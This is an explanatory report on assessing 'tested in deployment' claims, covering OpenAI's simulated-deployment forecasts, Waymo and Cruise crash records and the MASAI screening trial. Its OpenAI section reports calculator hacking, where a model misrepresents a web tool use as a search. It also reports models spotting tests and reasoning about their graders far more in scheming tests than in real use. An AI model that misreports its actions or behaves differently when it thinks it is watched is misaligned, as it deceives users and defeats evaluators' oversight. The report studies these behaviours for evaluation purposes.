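In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

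Across the three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers compared the simulation with the "challenging prompts" that OpenAI normally uses, which are real requests that caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Over all the tracked behaviours, including those for which OpenAI has no challenging prompts, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

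The forecast rates and the real ones also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Correlation is a weak test of the forecasts here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecast and the outcome. Reusing the rates for GPT-5.2 as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

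The researchers had preregistered a direct test of this comparison, predicting that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing would change, but it didn't. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The forecast registered before the release did no better on the same test.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most for safety, but an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in them, and a developer can't identify them before the release, when it can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and the real rate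 moved in the predicted direction for five of them. The three wrong predictions were all of improvements. A developer should therefore treat a forecast of a change this large as a reason to investigate, and should be especially wary when it predicts an improvement.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Because the traffic was the same, any difference from the real rates came from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old and new conversations to measure the effect of the change in traffic.

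In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Had it reproduced the real product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this. The paper presents the source of the errors as good news, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. The finding is also a warning against treating two systems as the same because they share weights. The simulation and the product had the same weights, yet calculator hacking was far more common in one than in the other.

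Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed nominally the same. For a typical behaviour, the variation within one deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes did occur between models. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during this period, and users' requests changed too, so the data can't show which was responsible. Either way, a rate that OpenAI measured in one week could be out of date a month later, even without a new version.

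Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions have effects. If a new refund agent replays an old request with live tools, it may pay the customer a second time. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

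The retailer could do something similar by using a copy of its order database and switching off payments. A recorded conversation is less useful once the new agent responds differently from the old one. If the old agent approved a refund at once and the new one asks for a photograph, the record doesn't show what the customer would have sent. OpenAI's method avoids most of this problem by simulating only the next reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

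Outsiders can't repeat the study with OpenAI's private data, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They drew 100,000 conversations and had each of the three new models answer them. On average the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, the forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could use such forecasts to notice a large difference between models, but not to check a developer's claim that a rate of misbehavior fell by a third.

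### What the replay cannot find

The same model grades the simulated replies and the real ones. If it can't recognise some kind of failure, it will miss that failure in both sets, and the forecast will appear accurate. Agreement between the two rates therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader detects the failures that matter. For several behaviours, the grader also relies on the tested model's written reasoning to judge its intentions, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

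OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At the retailer's planned volume, a failure at that rate would happen five times a year. For rarer failures, OpenAI suggests a form of importance sampling.

They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 1 in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and the audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is a single retrospective success, in which the audit detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the version that introduced it.

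### Whether models recognise tests

Replaying real conversations has another advantage over an ordinary test set, which is that the model has less reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They collected records of the model at work in real use, in simulated use and in six groups of standard tests, and asked separate copies of the model to classify each record as real use or a test:

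| Source | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Six groups of standard tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. The real conversations they mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

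A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested while it works. In the coding and mathematics tests, the researchers found no cases where GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In tests designed to reveal scheming, its reasoning did so 27% of the time, compared with 0.02% in real conversations. A second monitor, which checked for any reasoning about how others would check or score the model's work, found it in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.1% of real conversations. The monitor also rated this reasoning as having much more influence on the model's decisions in the tests.

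Good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the model may be responding to the test. Field data largely avoid this problem. These results come from one model and one company, which chose the tests, but the gap between 5% and 99% is too large for different tests to close easily.

Field data still cover only the situations that occurred. If none of the pilot's requests contained hidden instructions, replaying them with a new model can't show whether that model would obey such instructions. The gap is widest when the new version can do more than the old one, because nobody has yet tried to misuse abilities that no earlier agent had. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence about such jumps in capability.

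If the agent's instructions in a supervised pilot say that an employee will check every payment, the agent may be more careful, or less careful because it can rely on someone else to catch mistakes. When the retailer ends the checks, it will have to delete that sentence, and the agent will then be working under instructions that the pilot never tested. The retailer can find out whether this matters by deleting the sentence for a random half of the requests while staff still check every payment.

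## Comparing the record with human performance

Suppose the retailer's staff wrongly pay 1 in 850 refund requests, while the agent wrongly paid none of the 3,000 in its pilot. These figures don't show that the agent is safer, because the staff handled a different mix of requests. If staff wrongly pay 1 in 5,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 100 disputed ones, most of their errors come from disputes, which make up a tenth of their work. The pilot included hardly any disputes.

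The agent in the earlier example fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 50 disputed ones. It would look 15 times as reliable as the staff on the pilot's mix of requests, but on the mix the retailer expects over a full year, it would fail on 1 request in 500, more often than the staff would.

The retailer still needs something to compare the agent's record with, because a failure rate of 1 in 500 is good or bad only relative to the alternative. For a fair comparison, both records should cover the same kind of work over the same period and count the same types of events equally completely. Robotaxis are a well-documented case because police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades.

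### Which crashes to count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, the cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 372 crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. By these figures, the cars crashed 83% more often than people did.

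That comparison is unfair because it compares almost every scrape involving a robotaxi with only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to the police. During those years NHTSA made companies report even trivial contacts. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than a set amount of damage, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. More than half of all crashes in the United States go unreported, including about a third of those with injuries.

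Teoh and colleagues therefore read the company's description of each crash. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name, and answered yes, maybe or no. Their counts give very different results depending on which answers an analyst includes:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
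|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Yes and maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The researchers chose the middle row, which has a 95% interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Counting every "maybe" is the more cautious choice, but their check against police involvement is less reassuring than they suggest. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of "yes" crashes, 42% of "maybe" crashes and 16% of "no" crashes. Teoh and colleagues infer that they probably counted too many crashes, but "no" was by far the largest group. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless cars, the police would have been involved in about 83 crashes, not 64, and the reduction would be 59%. However, the police may attend a minor bump only because the car is a robotaxi.

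A seemingly objective rule, such as counting only crashes that led to a tow, can be worse than a judgement of this kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did, although the automated car was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it. Companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, even after slight damage.

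The human rate should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company's record counts its own crashed vehicles. In 2022 the American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The Tesla comparison described earlier uses a human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, which is close to the rate for crashes and would make Tesla's cars look nearly twice as bad as they should.

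Reporting rules also change. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The cars may well have improved, but in June 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report many of the smallest incidents, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

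### A checklist for comparisons

Researchers from universities, insurers and the robotaxi industry have tried to agree on how to make such comparisons. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, set out 15 recommendations, each with specific items that they mark as required or recommended. Some of the main requirements are:

- Deal with differences in reporting, and use the same units for both groups.
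- State where the cars drove and whether anyone supervised them.
- Identify the main sources of uncertainty.
- Where the right method is unclear, choose one that makes the automated cars look worse.
- Discuss the limits of any inference from minor crashes to severe ones.

Scanlon and colleagues recommend but don't require adjusting for differences in roads and driving conditions. A study can therefore satisfy all their requirements and still compare driving on city streets with driving on country roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that dividing crashes by miles doesn't by itself make a comparison valid.

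Teoh and Kidd of IIHS helped write the checklist, but four of its 15 authors worked for Waymo and two for Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi service. The industry therefore helped write the rules for judging it, although most of them are ordinary good practice in road safety studies.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo reports that its cars had 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles in these areas, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The company describes the difference as 95% fewer such crashes, or 55 fewer.

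The rounded rates don't show how few crashes there were, but a reader can work out the counts. Let E be the number of crashes expected at the human rate and O the number observed. Waymo gives the unrounded reduction as 94.82%, so:

E = 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58

O = 58 − 55 = 3

If crashes occur independently, a count of three has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing these limits by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the data support a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

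The same calculation for each city gives the following table. The upper bounds come from the method used earlier for the refund pilot.

| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes expected | Crashes observed | Published reduction | 95% upper bound, relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 94% | 19% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
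| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 100% | 158% |
| All | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% | 13% |

The evidence is strongest in San Francisco and weakest in Atlanta, even though Atlanta's published reduction is among the largest and San Francisco's is smaller. With 1.9 crashes expected in Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. Atlanta's record alone can't exclude a rate 58% above the human one. Waymo's record in other cities is a good reason to expect better in Atlanta.

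With only three crashes, one missing case would also change the result noticeably. Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and marks it as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The summary figures don't show whether this crash is one of the three. If it isn't, adding it would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

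Less severe crashes are more numerous. The published figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected, and about 80 that set off an airbag in any vehicle, compared with 437 expected. Both counts are about 82% below the expected number.

### How Waymo adjusts the human rate

The human rates in these comparisons are estimates, and Waymo makes several adjustments to them.

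About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by about 0.68. The true share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city, but even if it were zero, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes. If some of those also go unreported, the published reductions for them are slightly too small.

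Another adjustment deals with the mix of streets. Suppose human drivers in a city have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown and has four crashes per million miles looks 25% worse than that average. But human drivers with the fleet's mix would have 6.2:

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

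The fleet is therefore 35% better than people who drive in the same places. Waymo does this calculation for small areas of each city, weighting the human crash rate in each area by the share of its fleet's miles driven there. This is the same operational profile formula as earlier, applied to human drivers instead of the system.

The mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day. Driving is riskier late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues included happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the human rate is too low a benchmark and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

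Waymo also leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result doesn't cover driving at freeway speeds.

### Why the IIHS results differ

The IIHS study's figure of 68% looks much less favourable than Waymo's 82%, but it covers every crash that a person would probably report to the police, including those with only property damage. For crashes with injuries, the results almost coincide:

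| Injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as those in the IIHS study. Waymo counts any alleged injury, however slight, and raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues exclude injury claims that they think nobody would have reported, and do not adjust the human figure. Each method treats the two groups roughly consistently, so the ratios agree. Comparing 0.28 from one study with 3.77 from the other would give a reduction of 93%, which neither study supports.

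Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo said the IIHS study validated its earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But the two analyses cover largely the same cars and miles, so their agreement is evidence that Waymo's method is sound but doesn't show that its cars have done equally well on new roads. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo for mileage data and crash descriptions. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to do the same analysis of their cars.

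The results for single cities vary more. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 58%. One reason is that their human data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city itself. If the surrounding areas are safer to drive in, the human rate is too low for a fair comparison.

Another likely reason is that the local police record few minor crashes, which makes human drivers seem to crash less often than they do. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the result may reflect inconsistencies in what people report. The study's figures support this. Injuries occurred in 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the law requires drivers to report damage above only $300. When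 the comparison covers only crashes with injuries, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco rises from 35% to 76%, although this rests on just five Waymo crashes.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate. The difference is 3% in the paper and 4% in the press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The cars had two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. The 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to more than three times as many.

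This is about as much evidence as Waymo has on serious crashes in Atlanta, where the expected number was also 1.9. One case had no crashes and the other had two, which works out to "100% fewer" and "4% more" than expected. Anyone who dismisses one figure as noise should dismiss the other too.

### Slow streets, average drivers and empty cars

Critics argue that Waymo's cars drive in easier conditions than people do. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the Waymo crashes they included were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None of the Waymo crashes were on roads with a limit above 45 mph, but 20% of the human crashes were. Crashes at low speed are usually less severe, so part of the difference in injuries may come from the roads.

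Waymo's adjustment partly addresses this criticism because it compares the cars with people driving in the same small areas. But an area can contain both quiet streets and a fast main road, and the adjustment may not separate them. Researchers would need the miles that each group drove at each speed limit, and Teoh and colleagues could not get those data.

The cities have mild weather. Human drivers there encounter as little snow as the cars do, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably quite a lot safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

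A second criticism is that the average driver is a low standard. The human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and these problems should never affect a machine. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car safe. They consider it legitimate to compare the cars both with the way people actually drive and with the way a person could drive.

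Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also says that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The missing rate matters less because Waymo's advantage is so large. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would be expected to have 29 instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer. Even drivers with a fifth of the average rate would have had about 12, which is above the 95% interval for Waymo's count.

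Researchers have also compared driverless cars with other groups of human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety features. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as its comparison group, since their driving resembles a robotaxi's more than the average commuter's does. Waymo had then driven only about 1 million driverless miles there, and it says the public data on ride-hailing drivers are still too limited for a full comparison.

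Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues included had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates the effect for crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is rough because cars with passengers may also drive at different times and on different routes.

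Whether to correct for this depends on whether the question is about public safety or driving skill. An empty car spares people from injury, which benefits the public but isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. The airbag figure is therefore the better measure of driving skill.

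Sceptics also worry that companies have an incentive to leave crashes out. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report them and that its sensors would detect them. But in 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Still, a crash that caused a serious injury would be hard to hide for long, because the victim, the police and the hospital would all know about it. The comparison also leaves out dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as passing stopped school buses.

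### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one. In the four urban areas covered by the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles outside freeways, or about 22 per billion miles. As a rough estimate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles at that rate.

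By late August 2026, driverless Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal crashes, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), and nobody held the cars responsible for any of them:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A human driver hit an empty Waymo car from behind while it was standing in traffic. One person died in the collision, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
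- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was turning right. Less than a second later, another driver ran over him and fled, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

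The Dallas crash is excluded because it happened after June and outside the five areas. That leaves two fatal crashes, compared with about six expected at the human rate. If the cars had fatal crashes at that rate, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. The 95% upper bound, calculated as for the refund pilot, is about 5% above the human rate. The record therefore suggests that the cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the evidence is slightly too weak to show this at the 95% confidence level.

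The result depends on the human rate chosen for comparison. RAND's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths, instead of the six fatal crashes expected at the IIHS rate, and a count of two would be unremarkable. The IIHS rate is a better match because it comes from similar places, excludes freeways and counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes rather than people killed. It is still an average over whole urban areas, and Waymo's cars drive mostly in particular parts of them. Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles in RAND's best-known calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths.

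Counting only crashes that the cars caused gives zero. For a fair comparison, the human figure would also have to exclude drivers who were not at fault, as many in those 4,895 cases were not. If half of them were responsible, about three such crashes would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%, so the result is also borderline by this method.

The reduction in serious injuries can't be used to estimate the effect on deaths either. Scanlon and colleagues warn that severe crashes have partly different causes from less severe ones, so a given percentage fall in one kind doesn't imply the same fall in the other. Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover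 only crashes that human drivers caused or failed to avoid, so they can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only the software would make.

### One record, many versions

Waymo's vehicles drove the 271.3 million miles over several years, during which their software and hardware changed. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for statistical comparisons, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Waymo evaluates each new version through a separate internal process before release.

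A pooled record could easily hide a bad version. Suppose one release drove 5 million miles and was as dangerous as human drivers. It would cause about one serious crash, raising the total from three to four, and the published reduction would still be 93%.

Comparing successive editions of Waymo's figures gives some idea of how its latest versions perform. The data to December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles and showed 92% fewer serious crashes than expected at the human rate, or 35 fewer, which implies three observed and 38 expected. Six months later, the total was still three, while the expected number had risen to 58. The last 100 million miles therefore added no serious crashes when about 20 would be expected, which gives an upper bound of about 15% of the human rate. Some police reports may have arrived too late to be included, but only a large number of missing cases would change the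 conclusion.

This evidence supports the versions of Waymo's system that were on the road in early 2026. It is weaker for the Ojai, a new vehicle that Waymo is introducing in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, and weaker still for other companies. William Riggs, who directs a research programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best current technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

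### A randomised comparison in breast screening

Most of the disputes about Waymo arise because its cars and human-driven cars differ in many ways besides the driver. A randomised trial avoids this problem because its groups differ systematically only in whether they get the AI system.

The Swedish MASAI trial applied this design to breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

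With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. The share of women they called back unnecessarily was almost the same, at about 1.5% and 1.4%. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. That number would be higher if the system overlooked dangerous tumours.

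The researchers published this result in *The Lancet* in early 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure. It may be better, but the trial doesn't establish that.

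The trial also reported higher sensitivity in the AI-supported group, where screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it.

Randomisation removes the main doubts about the Waymo comparison. Women in both groups came from the same places over the same months, and the same health service recorded their cancers. The groups should be balanced on age, breast density, family history and anything else that affects cancer risk, including unknown factors. The researchers didn't need to estimate how many cancers had gone unreported or reweight one group to resemble the other.

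The trial compared two ways of working, both with radiologists, so it can't show how the AI system would perform alone. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, which may have affected how carefully they read the mammograms. They were fairly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in one country. A hospital elsewhere, or one with a newer version of the software, would have to ask whether the results still apply. Although the trial included more than 100,000 women, its main result rests on 175 interval cancers, and it has not shown whether fewer women die.

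A similar trial of robotaxis would assign ride requests at random to a driverless car or a human driver. It would need roughly 70 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 80% reduction in serious crashes. Waymo's fleet covers that distance within months, but a ride-hailing service with human drivers would have to take part on the same scale, and passengers would have to accept whichever car arrived.

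The randomised trial suggested earlier for the retailer would be much easier to run. It should include the disputes, and the auditor shouldn't know who handled each request. If the agent wrongly paid 1 in 500 requests and the staff 1 in 850, about 36,000 requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take less than a month at full volume.

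## How "tested in deployment" claims are assessed

Developers who call a system "tested in deployment" usually cite one figure, such as 3,000 requests or 1 million miles. That figure is relevant to only one of the six premises, so an assessor has to ask about the other five.

### Questions for the developer

| Premise | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough exposure | How many failures would the trial have produced if the system were just bad enough to reject? | The exposure, the failure count and the highest acceptable failure rate |
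| Similar conditions | What kinds of case will later use contain, and how many of each did the trial contain? | Cases and failures by kind, with the mix expected later |
| No extra help | Who could correct the system, and how often did they? | A log of interventions, including what the system was about to do |
| Failures noticed | If something had gone wrong, who would have known, and how soon? | Results of random audits or planted errors |
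| Same system | Which version produced the record, and which version will people use? | The version number for every case, and a list of later changes |
| Fair comparator | How well does the alternative do on the same kinds of case? | The alternative's failure rate under the same counting rule |

To assess exposure, the assessor multiplies the number of cases by the lowest unacceptable failure rate. If the result is below three, a record without failures can't rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The retailer wants fewer than one wrong payment per 10,000 requests. At that rate, 3,000 requests would produce 0.3 wrong payments on average, so finding none is only weak evidence that the system meets the retailer's target.

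The questions about human help and software versions are the easiest to ask. A developer can answer both in one email, and the answers may show that months of data are barely relevant to the planned use.

Some developers will cite trade secrets and refuse to answer. The assessor should then make a cautious assumption, though a refusal doesn't show that anything went wrong. Without a version log, the assessor should count only cases since the last known update. If nobody has measured detection sensitivity, the assessor might assume that monitoring detects half of all failures, which doubles the upper bound on the failure rate.

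### What the refund pilot supports

Suppose the retailer answers with figures from the earlier examples. The pilot contained 2,990 ordinary requests and 10 disputed ones, and the agent stayed the same throughout. Staff stopped 12 payments, all of them wrong. An expert audited 300 random requests in full, and the ordinary monitoring notices about half of the wrong payments among the rest. The strongest claim the retailer can then make about wrong payments is:

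"When an employee checks each payment, this version of the agent sends out a wrong payment on fewer than 1 in 550 ordinary requests like those in the pilot (95% confidence, assuming requests are nearly independent)."

At 1,000,000 requests a year, that bound allows about 1,800 wrong payments. It also can't show that the agent is as good as the retailer's staff, who wrongly pay 1 in 5,000 ordinary requests. To show that, the retailer would need about 15,000 requests without a failure, and monitoring that misses nothing. The claim doesn't cover disputes.

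The case for dropping the check is much weaker. The agent prepared at least 12 wrong payments in 3,000 requests, a rate of at least 0.4%, which is 40 times the retailer's target. Reported in full, the pilot is a good argument for keeping the check.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, passed 1 million driverless miles in early 2023, most of them in San Francisco. In April it reported that, compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 53% fewer collisions, 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92% fewer collisions in which they were the main cause. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

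The human baseline was better than most because it came from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, whose work resembles a robotaxi's, and included minor contacts that police records leave out.

Cruise's comparison was weak because it covered too few miles. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for San Francisco is about 0.4 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles. A fleet with that crash rate would have a 67% chance of driving 1 million miles without such a crash. Cruise's comparison therefore provided evidence about minor collisions, which are common enough to count, but very little evidence about severe ones.

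An assessor could also have asked people outside the company. By August, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews, most of which would not appear in a count of collisions. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

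Cruise's cars also relied on remote help. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. The company's chief executive said the cars received such help 2% to 4% of the time. Advising a car is different from driving it, but the published comparison still measured the cars and remote staff working together, rather than the cars alone.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven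 on without checking.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had not told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

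More driving would probably not have exposed the fault in time. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By October its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%. Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

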